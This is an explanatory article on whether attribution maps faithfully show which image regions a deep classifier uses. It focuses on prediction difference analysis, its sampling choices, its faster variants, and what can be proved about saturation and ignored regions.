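# Do attribution maps show the image regions that a deep network uses to classify?

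## Attribution maps and what it means for one to be faithful

An attribution map assigns each pixel or region of an input image a number representing its contribution to one prediction by an image classifier. Software usually draws these numbers as colours over the image, so the maps are also called heat maps or saliency maps. A hospital with a tumour detector, for example, would like to know whether the detector's predictions depend on the tumour or on something else in the scan. A map can show this only if the regions it marks are the ones the network's output depends on. This is difficult to check, partly because "depends" has more than one meaning.

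### From pixels to class scores

A photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes about 150,000 of them. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole series as a single formula:

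f(x) = Wₘ φ( … φ( W₁x + b₁ ) … ) + bₘ

Here x is the image, the Ws and bs are the weights and constants, φ is the non-linear function and m is the number of layers. The last layer outputs one number per class, the class score. This raw score is called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits of all classes into probabilities that add up to one. It matters whether a map is for the logit or the probability, because a region can raise the probability of "cat" just by lowering the logit of "dog". A map for the cat probability should then mark that region, but a map for the cat logit should not.

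Training adjusts a network's weights over many labelled photographs until the right class tends to get the highest score. It does not constrain which part of the photograph the score depends on. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset in which only the polar bears stand in snow. A network could get every polar bear right by detecting snow and ignoring the bear.

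### How the methods arrive at a map

An attribution method takes a network and one image and returns a number for each pixel or region. Wang and colleagues point out that this problem has no unique solution, because there are as many unknowns as pixels and only one class score to divide among them. Each method therefore has to add assumptions to produce a map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort these into five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference image to compare with, what path to follow from the reference to the real image, which altered images count as neighbours, and what quantity to conserve when passing credit back through the layers. They argue that every method makes such choices, and readers cannot see them from a heat map alone.

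Gradient methods compute how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the rates for all pixels. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative gradients during this pass.

Class activation maps use a late layer of a convolutional network, whose layers roughly preserve the spatial layout of the image. The layer's output is a stack of small grids, each showing where a learned pattern occurs. The method sums the grids, weighting each by its importance for the class, and sets negative totals to zero. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, calculates each weight by averaging the gradient of the class score over the grid. The grids are typically only 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells, so the map is blurry when enlarged to the size of the image.

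Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the class score and uses fixed rules to redistribute it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

Removal methods cover or replace a region of the image and record how the score changes. Occlusion uses a blank patch, RISE uses many random masks, and prediction difference analysis uses sampled image content.

LIME and SHAP also switch regions off, but in combinations. LIME has the network score many copies of the image, each with a random set of regions missing, then fits a simple additive model to the scores. The model's coefficients form the map. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes as a feature's average marginal contribution across all possible subsets of features. With 50 regions there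 are more than 10¹⁵ subsets, so the software estimates the average from a sample.

### Faithful and plausible

An attribution map is faithful if it highlights the regions that the network's output depends on, and plausible if it highlights the regions that a person would expect to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models, and it applies unchanged to image models. They also concluded that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Human ratings measure plausibility, as do comparisons with regions that annotators have outlined.

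Showing that users work better with explanations also doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

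An unfaithful map can mark a region that the network does not use or leave out one that it does. Wang and colleagues list a requirement, called sensitivity in the literature, that rules out both errors. A feature must get a non-zero number if changing it alters the prediction, and zero if the model does not depend on it.

A small example makes the errors concrete. Suppose a classifier of farm animals computes its score for "cow" as

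4 × tag + 1 × head + 0 × body

where "tag" is a yellow ear tag, and each term equals 1 if the region is visible and 0 if something neutral covers it. A photograph that shows all three regions scores 5, of which 4 points come from the tag. Now take a map with a bright patch in the middle of the cow's body. Most people would approve of it, because the body is most of the cow. Yet the map makes both errors at once: painting over the body would leave the score at 5, and painting over the unmarked tag would bring it down to 1. The faithful map, with a bright spot on a piece of plastic, would strike the same people as broken. A map that marked tag and head equally brightly would have the right regions in the wrong proportions, and it seems sensible to call it partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for a graded notion of this kind, on the grounds that a strict yes-or-no standard would fail every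 method.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, describe a hypothetical tumour classifier whose positive training scans all have a small cross at the bottom. The network learns to use the cross, so a correct map marks it, but a user rates the map as bad. This situation could also arise in practice.

A sharp map can mislead, just as one that fits the object well can. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), maps from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, closely fit the fingers, while Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and a little beyond. The paper concludes that the sharper maps are less faithful, because the network's confidence fell by an average of 97.40% over 200 test images when only the area they marked was left visible. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because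 the measure favours larger maps whatever the network does. Domeniconi and colleagues note that a map marking the entire image gets the best possible result on it.

### Several meanings of "used"

In the cow example, every reasonable way of measuring a region's contribution gives the same result because the score is a plain sum. These measures give different results for deep networks, whose scores are not plain sums.

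Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, provide a notation that makes this easy to see. They bring 26 explanation methods, occlusion, LIME and SHAP among them, under one scheme. Let D be the set of all regions and let u(S) be the class score when only the regions in a set S remain. Then

- the loss when region i goes missing is u(D) − u(D without i), which is what occlusion and prediction difference analysis compute;
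- the gain when region i appears alone is u(i only) − u(nothing);
- the Shapley value averages the gain from adding region i over all the sets it could join.

Gradients add a fourth measure, how much the score responds to a tiny change. The table shows all four measures for the cow and for two altered versions of the network. One version gives the full score of 4 if either the tag or the head is present, and the other does so only if both are.

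| Rule for the score | Gradient | Loss when missing | Gain when alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × tag + 1 × head | tag 4, head 1 | tag 4, head 1 | tag 4, head 1 | tag 4, head 1 |
| 4 × min(1, tag + head) | tag 0, head 0 | tag 0, head 0 | tag 4, head 4 | tag 2, head 2 |
| 4 × tag × head | tag 4, head 4 | tag 4, head 4 | tag 0, head 0 | tag 2, head 2 |

When either the tag or the head is enough to produce the score, a removal map is blank, because covering one region leaves the other to maintain the score. This is called saturation. The map correctly shows that removing one region would not change the score, but it does not show where the score came from. When both regions are necessary, a map made by showing one region at a time is blank instead. The Shapley value avoids blank maps, but it gives the tag and the head 2 points each in both cases, so a reader cannot tell whether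 either region is enough or both are needed.

Sensitivity and contribution can also differ when the score is a plain sum. In a photograph of a cow without an ear tag, the gradient for the tag is still 4, because the score would rise if a tag began to appear, but the tag contributes nothing to the score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes methods that measure the response to infinitesimal changes from those that measure a feature's effect relative to a baseline. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two groups separately because they capture different things.

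Other methods look for a set of pixels that jointly affects the classification. Dabkowski and Gal define the smallest sufficient region, which alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents one. In their 2017 example, a photograph of seals, the sufficient region was a small piece showing parts of one face with whiskers, and from it the network was still over 90% confident of "seal". The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover all the evidence for seals. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example with a picture of two dogs, where one dog is enough to keep the label but both must be altered to change it. A map that highlights one dog therefore faithfully shows what is sufficient for the label, but not what must be altered to change it.

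Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, measured how much such sets differ in size on three standard networks and three photograph collections. Their software ranks the pixels by estimated causal influence and restores them in that order to an otherwise blank image. On average, about 4% of the image was enough to restore the original class, while restoring the original confidence as well took about 53%. One network labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but gave the sufficient pixels alone the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. The 4% figure also depends on the ranking, and was 14% with LIME's ranking. Finding the smallest possible set is computationally intractable, so these percentages describe the smallest sets that a good search found.

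Sufficiency is fragile, too. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that a network classified as a ladybug, as it did the full photograph. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the class to a newt. Showing more of the true image can therefore make the answer worse, and a region suffices only with a particular filling of the rest. Whether removing a region destroys the classification also depends on the filling. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) points out that a search for destroying regions requires replacement content inside the region, while a search for sufficient regions requires it outside.

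The measures agree about unused regions, such as the cow's body, whose content cannot change the class score whatever the rest of the image holds. An unused region has zero gradient, removing it does not change the score, it adds nothing alone or on average, and no smallest set includes it. RISE is an exception only in scale. It reports the average score over the masked images in which a region is visible, so with each region hidden half the time, the body would get 2.5, against 3 for the head and 4.5 for the tag. Only the differences between RISE's numbers are informative. A mark on a used region may be right in one sense and wrong in another, but ranking an unused region above a used one is wrong in every sense.

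### Why photographs have no answer key

In the cow example, we can use the formula to check which map is right. We also have the formula for a deep network, but it has millions of weights, so nobody can work out from it which map is right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because if we had a true explanation to grade the maps against, we wouldn't need the maps.

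The outline of the object, which many datasets supply, is a poor substitute for knowing which regions the network uses. Mucsányi and colleagues reject it because it depends only on the image and the label, not on the network. If the network relies on the background, a method that finds the object more accurately gives a worse explanation. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of bird species that appear only against particular backgrounds, such as trees, where the background may be part of what the network has learned. An odd-looking map therefore means either that the method has failed or that it has exposed a real shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't what the task is about. We can't tell which by looking at the map.

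Researchers have to rely on indirect measures of faithfulness, which can disagree. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Work on images sometimes obscures the problem by giving a measure the same name as the property. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, uses "Faithfulness" as the name for the gap between the results of restoring and of deleting the marked regions.

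Researchers have tried several ways to get around the missing answer key. Some prove what a method's numbers can and cannot mean for whole classes of networks. Deletion tests remove the marked regions and track the class score. Other tests scramble the network's weights or alter the image, then compare the maps before and after. Some researchers build networks with a blind zone, a part of the image that cannot affect the output, so any mark there is an error. Others plant a signal in the training images or construct the images from scratch. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same backgrounds for every class so that the background could not help the network classify. Even this answer key is approximate, because it marks the whole triangle and a network may use only one corner. Practical use also provides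 evidence, since people have tried to use maps to catch shortcuts in medical scans and elsewhere.

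## How prediction difference analysis finds regions for and against a class

Prediction difference analysis is a removal method that gives each pixel a number, which is positive if the pixel counts for the class and negative if it counts against it. The number estimates how much the network's confidence in the class would change if the content around that pixel were unknown. An image network cannot run with part of its input missing, so the method has to replace the missing content, and much of its history concerns what to replace it with.

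### Origins

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed the method in 2008 for classifiers in general. They compared p(c | x), the probability of class c for the input x, with the probability of c when one feature of x is unknown. They considered three ways to get the second probability, which Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) list in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*. The first is to label the feature as unknown, which few classifiers allow. The second is to retrain the classifier without the feature, which for images would mean training a new network for every pixel. The third is to simulate the feature's absence by inserting many possible values for it, running the classifier on each, and averaging the predictions, with more weight given to common values.

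Zeiler and Fergus (2013) separately developed a simpler version for image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. To test whether a network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings, they slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable class. In a picture of a car, the network was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest pattern in a late layer was the text on the car. They concluded that the network does locate objects, but the paper shows only three such photographs.

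A grey square has its own colour and four sharp edges, and the network may respond to those. According to *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (Zhou and Kainz, 2018), Zintgraf and colleagues object that the patch feeds new information into the model. Using random pixel values instead, a method that *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) credits to Zhou and colleagues (2014), has the same problem, since few photographs contain a square of noise.

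In a short workshop paper, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) slid a square across the image, as Zeiler and Fergus had. But they filled the square with sampled image content and averaged the predictions, as Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had done for single features. The 2017 paper gives a fuller account.

### The algorithm

The procedure takes an image x, a class c and a trained network.

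1. Run the network on the original image and note p(c | x).
2. Place a window w of k × k pixels in one corner of the image, and a larger patch of l × l pixels around it.
3. Fill the window with sampled content that fits the frame, meaning the pixels of the larger patch outside the window. Run the network on the altered image. Do this S times and average the class probabilities. The average is the estimate of p(c | x without w).
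4. Compute the weight of evidence (below) from the two probabilities. Add it to a running total for each pixel in the window, and add one to each pixel's count.
5. Move the window by one pixel and repeat until it has covered every position. Then divide each pixel's total by its count.

For photographs, Zintgraf and colleagues set k = 10, l = 14 and S = 10. The window then has 100 pixels and the frame around it has 96. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 215 × 215 = 46,225 window positions, so one map takes about 462,000 runs of the network, 10 at each position.

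The windows are larger than one pixel because removing a single pixel out of 50,000 should hardly change a network's output. Removing every possible combination of pixels would capture more, but there are far too many combinations, so the method uses connected squares as a compromise.

### The weight of evidence

The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offered several ways to compare the two probabilities, and Zintgraf and colleagues chose this one:

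WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w)

The unit is the bit, and one bit means that the window's content doubles the odds of the class. The table gives four cases.

| Probability with the window | Probability without it | Odds | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 9 → 1.5 | +2.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 9 → 19 | −1.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 99 → 9 | +3.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.46 | 1.22 → 0.85 | +0.52 |

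In the first case, removing the content lowers the probability of the class, so the content was evidence for it, while in the second the probability rises, so the content was evidence against it. The last two rows show the effect of using odds. The probability falls by 0.09 in both, but the fall from 0.99 counts almost seven times as much because the total probability of the other classes rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%.

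A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would make the logarithm infinite. To prevent this, the method first applies the Laplace correction, which replaces each probability p with (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training images and K the number of classes. ImageNet, the collection of photographs used here, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.8993 and a probability of 1 becomes 0.9992. With this correction, no window can receive more than about 31 bits.

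Steps 3 and 5 each take an average, which loses information. An average probability of 0.6 can come from ten fillings that all gave about 0.6, or from five that gave 0.9 and five that gave 0.3. The map looks the same in both cases, although in the second the probability depends heavily on what filled the window.

Averaging over windows blurs the map. Each pixel far enough from the image border lies in 100 windows. If the network depends on only one such pixel, an unused pixel five places to its right shares 50 of those windows and so gets half as much weight. An unused pixel ten places to the right shares none of them and gets no weight.

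### Marginal and conditional sampling

Step 3 requires a source of fillings. Ideally each filling would appear as often as it would in real photographs, given everything else in the picture:

p(c | x without w) = Σ p(filling | rest of x) × p(c | rest of x, filling)

The sum runs over all possible fillings. Nobody knows the first factor for photographs, so the method needs an approximation.

Marginal sampling replaces the pixels in a window without taking the rest of the image into account. Zintgraf and colleagues did this by copying the pixels at the same location from other images in the dataset, so a window of clear sky might be filled with part of a dog or a bookshelf.

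Conditional sampling takes the surroundings into account. It uses only the frame instead of the whole picture, because a pixel depends most on its near neighbours. It uses one statistical model for every position, because this dependence is about the same everywhere in an image. A longer preprint, also called *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), describes fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the pixel values of many l × l patches cut from ImageNet photographs. The distribution records the average of each value and how each pair of values varies together. Given the colours in the frame, it yields plausible colours for the window, such as more blue in a blue sky.

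Under conditional sampling, a region therefore gets a large number only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues regard the second condition as a benefit, because it gives less weight to redundant pixels. But it can also hide a region that the network uses. Suppose the yellow ear tag of the cow in the earlier example is larger than the 14 × 14 patch. When the patch is in the middle of the tag, the pixels around it are yellow, so the sampled filling is yellow too and the score doesn't change. The tag then gets numbers near zero except at its edges, although most of the score depends on it. Marginal sampling would reveal this dependence, but it would test the network on pictures with squares that don't fit their surroundings. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, mention a continuing debate over whether to use conditional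 or marginal sampling for Shapley values.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared conditional and marginal sampling on photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone. The maps from conditional sampling concentrated more on the object, while those from marginal sampling also marked pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. The researchers used conditional sampling for the rest of their experiments. The comparison doesn't show which maps were more faithful, since a network may well use the background around an ostrich.

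### Evidence for, evidence against and the softmax

Zintgraf and colleagues draw evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue. Their first example is a cockatoo that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, classified correctly. The bird's face is red and parts of its white body are blue. The network's second most probable class was "white wolf", so they suggest that the network took the body as evidence for a wolf. We cannot read a gradient map this way, because the sign of a gradient does not show whether the pixel's present content is evidence for the class.

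The cockatoo map shows how regions affect the probability after the softmax, where a region can count against one class just by supporting another. The method can also measure a region's effect on the logit, by subtracting the average logit over the fillings from the original logit.

An example with two classes shows how far the two maps can differ. A network's logits are 5 for "tabby cat" and 3 for "tiger cat", so the probability of "tabby cat" is 0.88. Removing one window lowers both logits by 1. The logit map for "tabby cat" gives this window +1, but the weight of evidence is zero because the probability doesn't change. Removing another window lowers only the "tiger cat" logit, from 3 to 2. The logit map for "tabby cat" gives this window zero, but the weight of evidence is −1.44 because the probability of "tabby cat" rises to 0.95.

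The experiments show the same contrast. For a photograph of elephants, AlexNet, an older network, gave its three highest probabilities to kinds of elephant. The logit maps for these classes looked alike, because the same features support all three. The probability maps differed mainly at the ears, which Zintgraf and colleagues think the network used to tell the three kinds apart. A user needs the logit map to see why the network recognized an elephant, and the probability map to see why it chose that kind.

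The workshop paper's map for a photograph of a golf ball is harder to interpret. AlexNet gave "golf ball" a very high probability, but large parts of the probability map were blue, with two intense red spots on the ball. Zintgraf and colleagues guess that the surface of the ball outweighed evidence for a rugby ball. A mostly blue map does not contradict a confident prediction, because the map's values need not add up to the prediction. Blücher and colleagues show that they do only under special conditions, such as a linear model with independent features.

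### Hidden units

Zintgraf and colleagues also applied prediction difference analysis to units inside the network, again using plain differences instead of log odds. A feature map is the grid of values that one learned filter produces. To describe one, they computed an attribution map for each unit in the grid and averaged these maps.

They did this for GoogLeNet with a photograph of a tabby cat. In the first layer, the maps show which parts of the picture activate simple filters such as edge detectors. A middle layer responded to larger features, including parts of the cat's face. Few filters in the last convolutional layer responded, which suggests that the filters there are highly specialised. Comparing several photographs, they found one filter in the middle layer that responded mostly to animals' eyes and another that responded mostly to background. The formula also works for removing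 hidden units instead of pixels, which would show how one layer influences a later one.

### Experiments on photographs

Zintgraf and colleagues tested three networks that others had trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the 16-layer VGG network. They used 10 fillings per window and saw no significant difference with more. On a graphics processor, a map took on average 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG. The workshop version used 20 fillings per window and took half an hour, one hour and five hours, respectively.

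The maps depended heavily on the size of the window. Removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on AlexNet, which surprised the authors, but the signs in such a map were hard to interpret. Windows of ten pixels gave a smoother map, and much larger windows gave a blurred one. The preprint adds that small windows mark the outlines of an object most strongly, whereas gradient maps mark its interior. Conditional sampling may partly explain this, because an edge is harder to predict from its surroundings than a patch of even colour. The outlines would therefore stand out even if the network used edges and even patches equally.

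The three networks gave different maps for the same photograph. For a hot-air balloon, AlexNet seemed to rely more on the sky, while VGG gave the basket far more weight than anything else. Since VGG's second choice was "parachute", the authors presume that the network had learned to tell the two apart by the square basket. This is still a guess, because the paper reports no test of it, such as pasting a basket under a parachute. For a penguin, the head counted for the class in VGG and against it in AlexNet. These differences are somewhat encouraging, since a method that merely outlined objects would have produced the same map for all three networks.

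### Experiments on brain scans

The 2017 paper also applies the method to magnetic resonance scans of 100 patients with HIV and 70 healthy people. The researchers converted the scans into maps of fractional anisotropy, which is sensitive to microscopic tissue damage. Each scan had 902,629 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and the researchers used 12 slices of it.

The classifier here was a logistic regression, not a deep network. It computes the log odds of a class as a weighted sum of the voxel values plus a constant. It was 69.3% accurate on a set of 70 patients and 70 healthy people, where guessing would give 50%. With windows of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels, a map took around half an hour to compute on an ordinary processor. The maps for patients and healthy people showed visibly different patterns, but Zintgraf and colleagues do not claim that the maps are medically valid.

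They compared their maps with a display of the regression's weights, which is common practice in neuroscience, and preferred their own because the weights looked noisier and were the same for every patient. The second reason is sound because a weight, like the gradient for a missing ear tag, does not show what the feature contributes to this score.

The first reason is weaker. A logistic regression is fully described by its weights, so this was the only experiment in the paper where the true contribution of each voxel could be calculated. If wᵢ is the weight of a voxel, xᵢ its value and mᵢ the average of the values that replace it, the voxel contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) to the log odds. When the weights are scattered, the true contributions may be scattered too. The maps look smoother at least partly because they average up to 27 overlapping windows. Comparing the maps with the formula would have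 measured how much this averaging distorts them, but Zintgraf and colleagues compared them only with the raw weights, and only by eye.

### How far the method is faithful by design

They also judged all their other maps by eye. To guard against cherry-picking, they printed results for 34 randomly chosen photographs next to gradient maps, but they did not test any of them for faithfulness. The workshop paper still claims that the method highlights "the things that the classifier uses", which may include the background.

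The way the method is built supports part of this claim. If the network doesn't use a region, every window wholly inside that region has a weight of evidence of exactly zero, whatever the filling. Only windows that cross the region's border can give its pixels a nonzero value, so with windows ten pixels wide, the map can wrongly mark the region only within nine pixels of its border. Many methods that work backwards through the layers lack this guarantee.

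The method can still miss a region that the network uses. Conditional sampling can recreate the content it was meant to remove, and because of saturation, removing a region barely changes the output if another part of the picture provides the same evidence. It is also unclear how much we can infer about the network's response to the real picture from its response to a partly invented one.

### Faster versions

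More than an hour per image is too slow for most uses. Zhou and Kainz found that the sampling took only about five minutes. Nearly all the rest was spent running the network, which they estimated took 172 minutes per map for VGG on their hardware.

Zhou and Kainz instead run the network once per window rather than ten times, filling the window with the average of all the fillings that the normal distribution could produce. This assumes that the network's output for the average filling is close to its average output over all fillings. The two are equal for layers that only multiply and add, but they can differ at a layer that sets negative values to zero. If two fillings give such a layer inputs of −1 and +1, it outputs 0 and 1, which average 0.5, but it outputs 0 for the average input of 0. They show that the error is small when the inputs vary little between fillings.

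Zhou and Kainz checked the shortcut on 200 images with AlexNet, comparing it at one window position with the average over 500 sampled fillings. The error was very close to zero for more than half of the images, and the shortcut made the method about ten times faster. This check shows that the fast version approximates the slow one, but it doesn't test whether either is faithful. Zhou and Kainz also point out weaknesses that their version inherits. The normal distribution models natural images poorly, and a narrow frame carries no information about the rest of the scene.

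Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the sliding window with superpixels, which are connected regions of similar colour. They divide the image into 2 regions, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. The software removes each region once and fills it with random pixels in the typical colour of the image's border, on the theory that borders mostly show background. The whole map needs 62 runs of the network after the first, which took about five seconds with GoogLeNet. The final map is the average of the five maps, one for each division. The method sets all negative evidence to zero.

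One example image shows two dogs, one of them a Samoyed. Erasing the Samoyed lowered the probability of the Samoyed class from 70.63% to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog or the grass had little effect. This is good evidence that the network used the Samoyed region in this picture.

Their wider evaluation is less informative. They selected 100 ImageNet pictures of a single object on a white background and measured how well each map overlapped with the object. Their method did best overall. They knew of a deletion test but didn't use it because they considered it unintuitive. Overlap with the object measures plausibility, and the setup also favours their method. When the filling matches the white background, removing a piece of background replaces white with white, so the region gets a number near zero whether or not the network uses it.

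### Generated fillings and interactions

Zintgraf and colleagues expected that a better model of images would produce better replacements for removed regions and better maps, but would require more computation. FIDO-CA, the method from *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, fills removed regions with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, but it isn't a direct successor to prediction difference analysis. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, classify FIDO-CA as a search for a set of regions that together support the prediction, whereas prediction difference analysis removes regions one at a time. In their scheme, the version of SHAP that uses conditional sampling is more similar to prediction difference analysis, differing only in how it combines the results.

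A realistic filling keeps the test picture closer to a real photograph, but it also makes the problem with the ear tag worse, because the better a model can predict what was in the gap, the more often it will put the same thing back. Blücher and colleagues warn that methods that inpaint a region with a generative model use a single filling per region, which gives a rough and potentially unreliable approximation to the average.

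Blücher and colleagues' own version, PredDiff, keeps the average and adds a measure of interaction between regions, which compares the effect of removing two regions together with the effects of removing each on its own. They illustrate it with a function that equals 1 if either of two inputs is 1, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both inputs are 1, replacing one of them with a random value leaves the result at 1, so each gets zero. Replacing both lowers the average result to 3/4, and PredDiff reports the difference of 1/4 as a joint effect. For the cow whose tag and head each suffice for the score, the ordinary map would be blank, but the joint effect would show that the pair matters.

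PredDiff also replaces log odds with the logarithm of the probability, log₂ p(c | x) − log₂ p(c | x without w). Blücher and colleagues show that with this choice, and with fillings drawn independently for the two regions, the joint effect is zero whenever the regions carry separate evidence for the class, which is not true of log odds. The change also limits how negative a score can be. If removing a region lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the region scores +0.58, but if removing it raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, it scores only −0.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, no region can score below −0.15 when the class has a probability of 0.9. The blue areas of a confident prediction therefore almost disappear because of the new measure, not because of any change in the network.

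Blücher and colleagues tested PredDiff against a known formula, though not on images. They generated data from an equation in four variables, with one term that combined two of them, and trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to reproduce it. PredDiff recovered the shape of each variable's contribution and found the interaction between the two combined variables. The forest only approximates the formula, but this agreement is more evidence than earlier work on the method had offered.

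On images, they again relied on inspection. For handwritten digits, they removed squares of 4 × 4 pixels and filled each one 600 times, which took less than 30 seconds per map. The maps marked the empty space that distinguishes a 4 or a 5, which an outline of the digit would miss. They also fine-tuned VGG to recognise bird species and examined five randomly selected photographs. Joint effects were largest between the superpixels with the highest individual numbers, while randomly chosen superpixels showed little interaction.

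## What can be proved about attribution scores

Some properties of attribution scores follow from their formulas and hold for every network. A proof can show that a method never marks a region the network ignores. It can also rule out an interpretation of the scores by constructing two networks that behave differently but receive the same scores.

### Regions the network ignores

The guarantee that prediction difference analysis gives an ignored window exactly zero has a short proof. Let f be the class score, w the content of a window and r the rest of the image. In its plain form, the method computes

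f(r, w) − Σ p(w′) f(r, w′)

The sum runs over the possible fillings w′, whose probabilities p(w′) add up to one. Marginal and conditional sampling differ only in these probabilities. If the network's output does not depend on the window, f(r, w′) equals f(r, w) for every filling, so the sum equals f(r, w) and the difference is zero. Sampling ten fillings, or even one, gives the same result as the full sum. The weight of evidence is also zero, because it compares two equal probabilities.

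Blücher and colleagues list this among the axioms that the method satisfies. This property also implies that if a window gets a nonzero score, the network uses something in that window.

The guarantee applies to whole windows rather than individual pixels. Because the map averages overlapping windows, credit can spread up to k − 1 pixels into an unused region, which is nine pixels when k = 10. An unused strip between two used regions must therefore be at least 2k − 1 = 19 pixels wide to guarantee that at least one of its pixels gets zero credit.

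### Saturation

An attribution score of zero does not prove that the network ignores a region, because of saturation. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) demonstrates this with the function max(x₁, x₂, x₃), where each feature is 0 or 1. At (1, 1, 0) the output is 1, and it stays 1 if we remove any one feature. All three features therefore get an attribution score of zero, although removing x₁ and x₂ together would change the output to 0.

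They then looked for the same effect in five networks trained on ImageNet, using a photograph of two zebras. They removed a zebra's head from one copy of the photograph and part of the body from two others. The table gives the probability of "zebra".

| Network | Original | Head removed | Part of body removed | Part of body removed (other copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
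| VGG16 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Inception v3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

No removal changed the probability by as much as 0.01, and the probability rose in four of the fifteen cases. Filling the gaps with noise led to the same conclusion. Using logits instead of probabilities did not always help, because Inception v3 and ResNet could still saturate.

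The table covers only one photograph, and it makes saturation look more complete than the maps of Zintgraf and colleagues would. Gu and Tresp subtract plain probabilities, whereas the weight of evidence magnifies changes near 1. Even with the Laplace correction, though, removing the zebra's head would count for only about half a bit in both VGG16 and DenseNet.

Their remedy, contextual prediction difference analysis, keeps each region in turn and removes all the others. The drop in the score is the joint contribution of the removed regions, and the method divides it equally among them. A region's final number is the sum of its shares. In the example, keeping only x₁ or only x₂ leaves the score at 1, so there is no drop to divide. Keeping only x₃ lowers the score from 1 to 0, and x₁ and x₂ get half each. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0). This calculation sets removed features to 0. If they took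 the values 0 and 1 equally often, the result would be (0.125, 0.125, 0).

The zero for x₃ is a coincidence of the example. For the farm classifier with the score 4 × tag + 1 × head + 0 × body, the same calculation gives the tag 4.5, the head 3 and the unused body 2.5. If the score were 4 × tag × head, no region would produce a score alone, and the tag, the head and the body would all get 4. The contextual method avoids this kind of saturation, but it no longer guarantees that unused regions get zero.

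For photographs, Gu and Tresp cut out a square patch, enlarge it to the full input size and classify it. This method runs hundreds of times faster than prediction difference analysis. It relies on the network recognising objects at any size and position, so Gu and Tresp consider it unsuitable for networks trained on handwritten digits.

In one of Gu and Tresp's examples, a photograph of a tiger, prediction difference analysis marked the grass in the background as well as the tiger. They call this an error that saturation could have caused, but they did not test whether the network ignores the grass. If a patch of grass well away from the tiger gets a nonzero number, then by the argument above the network is not ignoring that patch. Gu and Tresp themselves explain the marks by saying that removing some background lowers the score slightly, which means that the network does respond to the grass,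 although the map may give it too much weight relative to the tiger.

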